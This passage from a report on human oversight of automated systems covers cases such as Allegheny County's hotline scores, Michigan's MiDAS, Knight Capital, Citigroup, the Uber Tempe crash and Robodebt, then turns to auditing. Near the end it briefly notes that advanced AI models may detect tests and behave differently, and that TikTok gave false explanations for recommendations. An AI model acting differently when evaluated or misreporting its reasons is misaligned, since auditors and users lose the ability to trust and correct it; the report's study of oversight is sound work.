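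The March 2026 review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi covers research on pretrial release, sentencing and parole, mostly from the United States. They conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most. They found that judges often override the scores, and found no sign that judges rely on them too much. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence faded over time. By contrast, the analysts in the previous section adopted a coding agent's preferred option 86% of the time. Judges receive a score for a kind of decision they have made thousands of times, while the analysts were working in an unfamiliar field with an agent that did the work and argued for its choices. Automation bias evidently varies with the situation, so an organisation cannot assume it in advance.

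Some judges pay little attention to risk scores. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 Pennsylvania judges and eight other officials about a sentencing tool that judges called "useless" and "a waste of time". After years of public opposition, the state had cut back what the tool displayed to a small box suggesting that judges seek more information about some defendants. Many judges knew little about the tool, and local habits already determined when they asked for more information. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk, and those who did were probably more familiar with risk tools than most judges.

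Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%, possibly because judges expect less blame when a release the algorithm recommended goes wrong. Staff who follow a machine's recommendations may therefore be protecting their careers rather than trusting its accuracy.

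### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The best field evidence for letting people override comes from the Pennsylvania child welfare office whose staff Green mentioned. In August 2016, Allegheny County began giving its child abuse hotline workers a score from 1 to 20 for each family, based on official records. Workers used the score, the call and the records to decide whether to send an investigator. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the system marked the case for mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

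The county later discovered that a fault had been feeding wrong inputs into the score, often zeros in place of a history. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had done. Running this as an experiment would have been unethical, because it would have meant giving wrong scores to people protecting children.

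When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers sent an investigator in almost 60% of cases where it should have been higher, but in only about 30% of cases where it was correct or too high. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers had recognised real danger. Families who should have been marked for mandatory investigation were about as likely to be investigated even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

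Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases marked as mandatory and 57% of those marked by mistake, so they caught 43% of the mistaken marks. Judged only by the correct score, these overrides did more good than harm only if at least 40% of the marks were mistaken, which seems unlikely when most scores were close to correct. That standard is too strict, because the score measured long-term risk and a worker could have good reason not to investigate a high-risk family, for instance if someone had visited it recently.

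It is also unclear how many workers noticed anything wrong with a score. They may have decided from the call and the records and given the score little weight. That would still have protected the families. Overall, though, the tool did affect decisions. The share of calls investigated stayed at about 45%, but workers chose more high-risk families and fewer low-risk ones. The share of investigations that led to a new case or joined an open one rose from 37% to 44%.

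### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's MiDAS fraud system offers a cruder comparison, between cases that software decided alone and cases that involved staff. The 93% error rate given earlier for the automated cases comes from a partial review in 2016, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state finished checking in August 2017, and its full figures are somewhat less extreme. They appear in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

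| How the agency decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by software, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

If the two groups had started out alike, investigators must have stopped at least 86% of the false accusations, rather than the 94% that the earlier figures implied. But nobody assigned cases to investigators at random, so the true share could be lower. Even in most of the reversed cases, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to, though they hadn't meant to commit fraud.

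Staff may have corrected much less than the table suggests, because many of them applied the same rules as the software. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit brought by people accused of fraud, describes those rules. When MiDAS found a mismatch in someone's records, it sent them a questionnaire. If they didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the agency's "logic trees" required a finding of deliberate fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding even if the person also said they hadn't intended to give false information. Staff who decided cases used the same logic trees, so a person who never saw the questionnaire could be found to have committed fraud whether software or an official handled the case.

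Patti Jo Cahoo says this happened to her. An examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. Cahoo, who was no longer claiming benefits, did not answer it. A year later the agency demanded $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty.

It can even be hard to tell whether a person took part. A witness for the agency testified that an examiner had decided the case of another claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But the system's log labeled the decisions "batch", its term for automatic steps, and showed several steps within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

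The agency also erred by averaging wages over a whole quarter. If someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses their job and claims benefits for the other eight, their average wage is $500 a week, so they seem to have been working while they claimed. In May 2017, when the state had checked about half of the cases with staff involvement, this averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Australia's Robodebt scheme had a similar flaw. An official who treats the average as proof will repeat the error even if they read the file carefully.

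Michigan stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

### Overrides and discrimination

Overriding a machine can correct its bias or introduce bias, and Pruss describes studies that found both effects. Kentucky judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was Black, which widened the racial gap in release. In Virginia, judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same risk score, but they also departed from recommendations that would have lengthened sentences for young people. A later study in Allegheny County found that hotline workers reduced a racial gap that the scores alone would have produced.

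In an experiment published in 2025 by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany received advice from an AI system when deciding whom to hire or lend to. Some had a system that discriminated, and others had one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Those with the fair system made choices less biased by gender, though their own prejudices still had an effect. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

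Laws that rely on a reviewer to prevent discrimination face a serious problem. Advice to reject one woman looks like any other advice, and the bias may show only when someone compares many decisions. Even a well-intentioned reviewer can't easily make that comparison while handling one application at a time.

### What good overrides depend on

The hotline workers' clearest advantage was having information besides the score. They heard the call and could open the records behind the score, so they could still see a family's history when the score was miscalculated. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score might be less able to work without it, as Bainbridge warned about later generations of plant operators.

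Extra information helps only people who can tell which parts of it matter. All the judges in the mid-Atlantic city could get information about defendants that the algorithm didn't have, but it made most judges' decisions worse. Training could focus on which facts predict the outcome, and Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to consider a defendant's finances when they set bail. Nobody has yet tested whether such training would make an average judge perform as well as the best ones.

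An organisation could also find out which officials are good at overriding the machine. To distinguish an official whose overrides are right 60% of the time from one whose overrides are right half the time, it would need to know the outcome of about 200 of that official's overrides. A benefits agency could collect these quickly by having a second official decide the same claims without knowing what the first had decided. A court would find this much harder, because it can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. The organisation would then have to decide whether to let some officials override freely and require others to follow the machine. That might reduce errors, but a person's chance of an exception would depend on who handled their case.

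There is less evidence on the effect of time, since none of these field studies varied how long people had. De-Arteaga and colleagues list having time to inspect records as one likely reason for the workers' success, and cite earlier research in which time pressure made people rely more on automated advice. An agency that gives its reviewers 12 seconds per claim could therefore gain nothing by giving them access to every record.

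Pennsylvania and Michigan differed most in how much authority staff had to override the machine. Pennsylvania's hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop a case marked as mandatory, but they still dropped a third of these cases. In Michigan, a consulting firm had advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". That reluctance might have protected many innocent people, but the logic trees gave staff little chance to act on it. An examiner who doubted that a claimant's silence proved fraud would have needed the power to set aside the rule, and even then could have helped only the claimants whose files they saw.

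## Can a supervisor step in before the damage is done?

A Michigan examiner could at least finish reading a file before deciding it, but a supervisor on the loop has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act while the system keeps running. Official investigators have timed some well-known failures closely enough to identify which step went wrong.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes

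In 2012, Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter indicated that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

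The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, reports that Knight began installing new code on the program's eight servers on 27 July 2012. The new code reused the software switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

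On 1 August, the day the new code came into use, an internal system began emailing staff at 8:01 a.m. The emails named the program and an error, "Power Peg disabled", and staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them, so they missed a chance to correct the server before the runaway trading began.

When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders and kept going because the counter no longer stopped it. Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions, about $10 million a minute.

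Senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account as soon as the market opened, but they couldn't work out where it came from. The account collected trades from several sources. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits that applied and fell behind when trading was heavy. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made the problem worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too.

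Knight's staff could have disconnected the trading program without knowing what was wrong with it. But Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it, so its technology team tried to repair the program while it was still trading. If they had disconnected it after five minutes, Knight would have lost about $50 million, assuming it lost money at the average rate.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but no software enforced it. The unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute, so an enforced limit would have stopped the program in about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in another trading group. It had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a different system traded on leftover test data. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing only that problem instead of asking whether it could stop erroneous orders in general.

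### Citigroup: 14 minutes

Knight's staff noticed the trouble quickly but misunderstood it. At Citigroup in London, on 2 May 2022, a trader took more than ten minutes to notice his or her mistake, then understood it within minutes, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, the British markets regulator.

The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares, but at 8:54 a.m. typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion. The trader checked one field to confirm the size. Because a price feed was down, the software had multiplied the number of units by −1 instead of by the price, so the field displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected.

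At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, a British bank regulator, 65 of the warnings came from hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The trader could dismiss all the others with one click, and did so without scrolling. The warning about the order's total value might have been the most useful, but it showed only that the value was unavailable. A final box then displayed the correct total for the remaining orders, $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

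| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered them by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejected them on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading system suspended them after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still available to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader intended. Automatic controls had stopped 94% of the mistaken order by value. The trader was able to cancel much of the rest because the trading algorithm was spreading the sales over the day instead of selling everything at once.

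Two teams should have noticed the problem before the trader did. The desk that normally monitored these orders was on leave and had handed over at 8:48 to colleagues who usually monitored clients' orders. They received 284 alerts about large orders within about six seconds and escalated none. They were busy calling other desks and checking newswires to find out why European share prices were falling. The second team, whose software filtered out all but eight alerts, sent an email at 9:31, after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

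The trader discovered the mistake on a different screen. At 9:07 the firm's risk system showed a position of minus $800 million, and falling fast, when the trader expected about plus $1.1 billion. The trader then found the error in the order and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 9:10:30, but Citigroup still lost $48 million.

A hard block on the total value of an order would have prevented all of this. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013, but nobody had added it in London. The bank had also loosened a control that suspended trading in a share once its price moved by 5%. It raised the threshold to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and didn't review it until after the incident. People can neglect to maintain pre-set limits as easily as they can neglect to watch a screen.

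### Tempe: less than six seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US transport accident investigator, reconstructs the last few seconds:

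| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | Operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, but the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | Car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver could see her |
| 1.2 | Software predicts a collision and holds back from braking for one second |
| About 1 | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Alarm sounds as the software starts a gradual slowdown |
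| 0.02 | Operator begins to steer |

The operator of the self-driving car did not notice the pedestrian in time. Her phone was streaming a video, and she had spent about a third of the drive looking down. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails.

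The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but also listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Five months before the crash, it had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

Uber's design also made the operator's job much harder. The software waited a second before braking hard because Uber was worried about false alarms. Uber relied on the operator to act during that second, but the software didn't alert her. About 19 minutes earlier, the car had sounded an alert that it was handing over control, and she took the wheel three seconds later. That was a routine handover, so she might have been quicker in an emergency, but the alarm before the crash sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to do anything useful.

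The car, a Volvo, came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had disabled to avoid radar interference. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but when Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. Both results support Bainbridge's call for automatic responses to failures that unfold within seconds.

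### The Patriot batteries

Holding back is not always a safe automatic response. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, batteries of the American Patriot air defence system shot down one American and one British fighter, killing three aircrew. Another Patriot system mistakenly tracked a third friendly fighter, whose pilot bombed a radar in response. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* also reports that Patriots apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles. If so, two of the 11 targets they destroyed were friendly.

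The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, investigated the Patriots. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that they had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. It also found that the systems for telling friend from enemy performed poorly, and that the military couldn't combine the Patriot's radar data with information from other sensors.

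The most obvious failure was therefore misidentifying what the radar had detected. Giving operators more authority would help only if they had another way to identify the target. Otherwise, they would approve the same mistake. The problem wasn't new. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board's view that it was "not exactly a surprise", and its puzzlement that nobody had properly fixed it.

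A Patriot crew that holds fire until it is certain protects friendly pilots but may leave troops exposed to a real missile. The military could require a person's approval before firing at aircraft and allow automatic fire at ballistic missiles, which leave less time to decide. That works only if the system can reliably tell a plane from a missile.

### A five-second pause

The crash of 6 May 2010 is a more encouraging case, because an automatic pause came just before the recovery. That afternoon, American share prices and the futures linked to them fell steeply within minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index, reached its lowest price of the day, and an automatic rule on the exchange stopped trading in it for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The rule is meant to keep falling prices from triggering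 automatic sell orders that push prices down further.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, argued that the pause gave buyers time to return, which led to the rally that restored order in the share market. It was responding to the joint findings of American regulators' staff, listed in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, and the rule applies only after extreme price moves, when prices might have bounced back anyway. But the timing is striking, and the regulators' joint advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

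The committee warned that a five-second pause might be too short if major news broke. It is too short for a supervisor to investigate anything. Trading programs and a few people already at their keyboards could adjust their orders in that time, so the pause is better evidence for the value of stopping than for the value of human judgement. The five-minute pauses that exchanges later introduced for individual shares leave more time for human judgement.

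### Driverless cars and remote staff

Driverless taxis now operate with no one in the driver's seat, and the people who help them work remotely. If a remote worker needed 20 seconds to understand the view from a taxi's cameras, a taxi going 45 mph, about the speed of the Uber car, would travel a quarter of a mile in that time. The car therefore has to handle emergencies by itself. Under the industry's standard scale of automation, a car that drives itself without a person ready to take over must also be able to reach a safe state on its own, usually by stopping.

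Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has remote staff who answer questions from its cars, such as how to get around a blocked lane. The car's software continues to steer and brake. If a car is waiting safely, a slow answer delays its passengers but puts them in little danger. The staff's job is much easier than that of Uber's operator, who had to watch constantly and react within a few seconds.

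Stopping can also go wrong. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over while she was still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually the safe choice, but the software had misjudged what had happened.

Remote support also depends on cars needing help at different times. A company with enough staff for an ordinary day can have too few when one event affects the whole fleet. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a junction where the lights are out as a four-way stop, but they sent remote staff so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

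### Is a safe pause enough?

These cases suggest that people do better when a system can pause safely by itself and hand over a stable situation. A pause keeps the harm from growing while the person thinks. At Knight, a pause would have let staff find and fix the fault without losing $10 million a minute while they searched.

But in two of the same cases, people didn't use the time they had while the situation was stable. Knight's staff had almost an hour and a half before the market opened, and ignored 97 emails. Citigroup's order screen was in effect a safe pause, since the order stayed on hold until the trader responded. The trader could have cancelled the whole order at no cost, but dismissed hundreds of warnings instead. More time wouldn't have helped, because the trader didn't see anything that needed thought.

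The trader did much better 11 minutes later, after the sales had started, on seeing one number that was obviously wrong. That suggests a handover should put the most important fact first, in a form the person can compare with their expectations. At Citigroup, the first line of the pop-up could have compared the order's total with the desk's usual order size. When that total was unavailable, the software could have refused to continue. Knight could have sent one alert to the person responsible for the servers instead of 97 emails to a group.

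But a few accidents can't prove the general rule, and they make supervisors look worse than they are, because investigators study the interventions that failed and seldom count those that worked. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In one, an operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. The operator may well have prevented a head-on collision, but the event was recorded as a crash. It might not have been recorded at all if the operator had also avoided the parked car.

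Uber's fatal crash would look the same whether its operators had handled 199 of 200 dangerous moments or one of two. Accident records also leave out the successes of automatic limits, since a blocked order rarely leads to an investigation. The Citigroup notices are unusual in reporting how much the software stopped.

Companies could collect the missing figures. Uber's operators already had a button marked "Critical" to press after they took over in a potentially hazardous situation. For each of those takeovers, engineers could simulate what the car would have done if the operator had not intervened. This would show how many crashes the operators had prevented, and how often they had taken over needlessly or made things worse.

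## What auditors who understand law and code can find

Engineers who simulated Uber's past takeovers would be working as auditors, with weeks to study a few seconds of driving. Auditors can also find software that breaks the law while doing exactly what its designers intended, because they chose an unlawful rule. A supervisor watching the live system would probably never notice this kind of fault. Unlike at Knight Capital, where the software sent orders that nobody wanted, nothing malfunctions. No alarm sounds, and the results look normal because they have always looked that way.

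A lawyer or a programmer working alone may miss such a fault, because finding it requires knowing both that the code divides a year's income by 26 and that the law doesn't allow this. A lawyer who learns that an agency checks people's income and recovers overpayments will find nothing wrong with the policy. A programmer who reads the code can confirm that the division is correct without knowing that it is unlawful.

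### How averaging created debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, made this mistake on a national scale. It aimed to recover supposed overpayments of benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. In July 2023 an official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reported that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging" and that this use of it was neither accurate nor lawful. The law based each payment on what the person earned in that fortnight, but the scheme took their income for the year and assumed they had earned it evenly.

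Suppose a person earns A$1,300 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other 13, earning nothing. Their income for the year is A$16,900, or an average of A$650 a fortnight. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses an invented benefit of A$550 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150.

| Each fortnight | While working | While on benefit |
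|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$1,300 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$650 | A$650 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on actual income | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | None claimed | A$300 |

Averaging makes it look as if the agency overpaid this person by A$250 in each of 13 fortnights, so the agency demands A$3,250 that they never owed.

A tester could easily miss the problem because averaging gives the right answer for anyone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It also creates no debt for someone with the same uneven wages who claimed benefit all year. That person was due A$550 in each of the 13 fortnights without work and nothing in the others, or A$7,150 in total. Averaging would put the total at A$7,800, so the agency would seem to have paid too little. Whether averaging creates a false debt depends on when a person earned their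 money and when they claimed. A tester has to know that the law treats each fortnight separately to think of testing the cases that go wrong.

### The people who raised the legal problem

Government lawyers had identified the fault before the scheme began. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that the Department of Human Services set out the scheme's main features in June 2014, in an internal paper that didn't identify legislation as a barrier. Human Services told the Department of Social Services about the idea in October but made clear that it would develop the proposal alone. Social Services sought its own legal advice and was told in November that averaging "did not accord with legislation".

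Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the Human Services compliance branch, also had reservations in 2014 about putting the proposal forward untested, according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023). Other public servants told the commission anonymously that they had felt silenced, and some left the public service.

In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes described a rushed scheme, little interest in whether it was legal, and public servants who went to great lengths to oblige ministers seeking savings. She also found dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of a legal basis. Technical ignorance has little part in the commission's explanation of why the government went ahead.

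Checks from outside the two departments failed too. *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, by Community Legal Centres Australia, reports that Australia's administrative appeals tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous decisions while the scheme was running. A successful appeal could cancel one person's debt, but the agency kept using the same calculation for everyone else. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the royal commission's final report made damning comments about the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner. The scheme ended only in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. By then it had more than 500,000 victims, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

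An auditor who understood both law and code would have found this fault quickly, but would mostly have repeated the lawyers' 2014 advice. Robodebt is therefore stronger evidence for giving auditors the independence to publish their findings, and for having someone with the power to act on them, than for requiring auditors to have unusual skill.

### An audit from start to finish

Auditors of a benefits system begin by turning the legal rule into a statement that a test can prove false. For the Australian rule, the statement could be "For every fortnight on benefit, the software calculates the payment from what the person earned in that fortnight." A lawyer has to confirm that the statement matches the law. Where the law is vague, as with "good cause" for a late claim, auditors should write down the interpretation they used so that others can dispute it.

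The auditors then need the code that ran, including earlier versions, along with the decision logs and a copy of the system to test. They should also request any legal advice about the design. An auditor with access to both Australian departments' files could have found the November 2014 advice without reading any code.

Next, the lawyer works out the correct answers to a set of invented cases by hand, and the programmer runs the same cases through the software. The lawyer should finish before seeing the software's answers, to avoid being influenced by them. The set should include people who start or stop work partway through a year. One wrong answer shows that a fixed rule is faulty, because the software will treat every similar case the same way.

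Invented cases can't show how many real people a fault has affected, or whether the records the software uses are right. In Allegheny County, for example, a fault fed wrong inputs into the families' risk scores. The auditors therefore also recalculate a sample of real decisions. As the earlier arithmetic showed, they need a much smaller sample if they concentrate on the people the rule is most likely to harm.

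Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, is a useful model for audit reports. As quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), it requires the auditor to give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must also recommend specific measures and a time frame for them.

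Financial auditors typically consider three risks when judging how likely their opinion is to be wrong. A draft of the DSA's detailed audit rules, discussed in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), used the same three: that a breach occurs, that the company's own controls fail to stop it, and that the audit misses it. If these chances are 40%, 50% and 20%, the chance of a breach that nobody catches is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 4%. Auditors themselves can reduce only the third risk, by testing more thoroughly.

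After reporting their findings, the auditors rerun the failed cases on the corrected software. The agency also has to find and repay the people it has already harmed. After Michigan stopped deciding fraud cases automatically, it took two years to finish checking its old ones.

### When nobody can read the rule

If a system uses a trained model, auditors can examine the training data and the code around the model, but they have to learn how the model behaves by experiment, because no line of code states its decision rule. For example, they could submit pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the results.

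*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of testing for social media platforms. To learn whether a platform targets advertisements at children, auditors would create accounts that behave like users of different ages, then record the advertisements each account receives.

The results of testing a trained model need more cautious interpretation than those of testing a written rule. A programmer who has read a rule can tell which untested cases it will treat like the tested ones. Nobody can be sure of that with a trained model, so auditors have to estimate an error rate from many cases. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which seemingly small choices, such as the length of each test session, changed the conclusions.

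The findings can also go out of date within weeks, because platforms keep retraining their recommendation systems on new data. Auditors of a benefits rule can compare the current code with the version they tested, and rely on their results if nothing has changed.

A system's own explanations of its output can't replace testing, because they can be false. In one study that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. Advanced AI models are also harder to test, because they may detect a test and behave differently during it.

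The DSA bans advertisements targeted by profiling people on sensitive data such as their health. A model that never receives health records might still infer from someone's browsing that they are ill. TikTok's auditors tested whether its software blocked advertisements that used forbidden keywords, but TikTok could pass that test even if it was targeting sick people based on their behaviour. A lawyer has to decide whether the law forbids the inference, and a programmer has to work out how to detect it.

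### Lawyers and programmers at one screen

A company's compliance staff, who check that it follows the law, can find a fault before anyone outside is affected. The EU trading standard described earlier requires a firm's compliance staff to understand in general terms how its trading algorithms work. Someone with that level of knowledge could ask how a benefits system calculates income and recognise an unlawful method without reading the code. But compliance staff depend on colleagues for honest answers, and their employer can overrule them, as happened to the public servants who doubted Robodebt.

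Lawyers and programmers can also write the software together, as some have done with French benefit and tax law in a programming language called Catala. *Catala* (2021) describes a French administration where lawyers were supposed to write instructions in ordinary language for programmers to turn into code. The instructions were often incomplete or ambiguous, so programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers. With Catala, they instead work side by side on a document that combines each piece of legal text with the code for it. The language's designers don't expect lawyers to write the code alone.

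Such a document would have put the Australian rule about fortnightly income next to a line of code that divided a year's income by 26, and a lawyer could hardly have missed the conflict. There is little evidence on how well lawyers in general can read Catala. Its designers tried it on 18 law graduates taking a master's degree in intellectual property and digital law, who were probably more comfortable with code than most lawyers. Catala also could not have stopped a department that had already decided to use averaging.

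### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 shows that an audit requirement can achieve little without enforcement. Employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote must publish an independent bias audit every year and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Those that don't comply face civil penalties.

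In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one possible violation among 32 companies, and the Comptroller's staff found 17 that it had missed, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. If all of these were real violations, the department caught about 6% of them.

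The law is hard to enforce because investigators rely on employers to disclose that they use a tool. If a company's website has no bias audit, the company may be breaking the law, or it may not use a tool that the law covers. Persistent investigators can find out which, even if they can't read code, by requesting the company's software contracts and asking its recruiters how they choose candidates.

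The Comptroller made 13 recommendations for improving enforcement. The review examined the department, not the hiring tools, so it provides no evidence on whether the tools discriminate. Even full compliance would not show how good the published audits were.

### The first platform audits

The DSA's audits have the opposite problem. Auditors did examine the platforms, but their testing was often thin. Solarova and colleagues compared the first reports, published in late 2024, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The accounting firm EY audited the first three, and KPMG audited TikTok.

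The firms used a general auditing standard that grew out of financial accounting. Its methods include inspecting documents, watching procedures, interviewing people, getting confirmation from third parties and independently repeating procedures. They work well for a payment approval system, which will probably run the same way next month as it does today.

One rule bans platforms from showing users ads based on profiling when the platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that they are under 18. YouTube's auditors reported that they had "validated with reasonable accuracy" that the platform could tell minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figure. Meta's auditors took reasonable certainty to mean the age that users had stated. Meta shows no ads to users it identifies as minors, but under that interpretation a 14-year-old who claims to be 19 counts as an adult. An auditor who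 understands code as well as law would want to know how many children this legally defensible interpretation misses.

Another rule requires platforms to let users change how they receive recommendations. Meta's auditors confirmed that the option existed and was easy to find. YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after a settings change, but didn't report how large the effect was. TikTok's auditors said they couldn't get enough evidence to judge whether the option had worked throughout the period, because they couldn't assess all the changes to the system.

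TikTok's auditors gave negative conclusions where they admitted such limits, while the other platforms' auditors gave positive ones despite similar difficulties. If that pattern continues, platforms will have reason to prefer auditors who look less closely. A better report would distinguish the breaches auditors found from the cases where they couldn't tell, and give the evidence for each positive conclusion.

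Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of the reports, and EY may have recorded its methods in confidential annexes. They also favour their own method of testing with simulated users. The auditors may have improved since their first attempt.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside auditors used to examine an AI model mainly when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before release. Tests of the finished model could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, for example. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the model alone.

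Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

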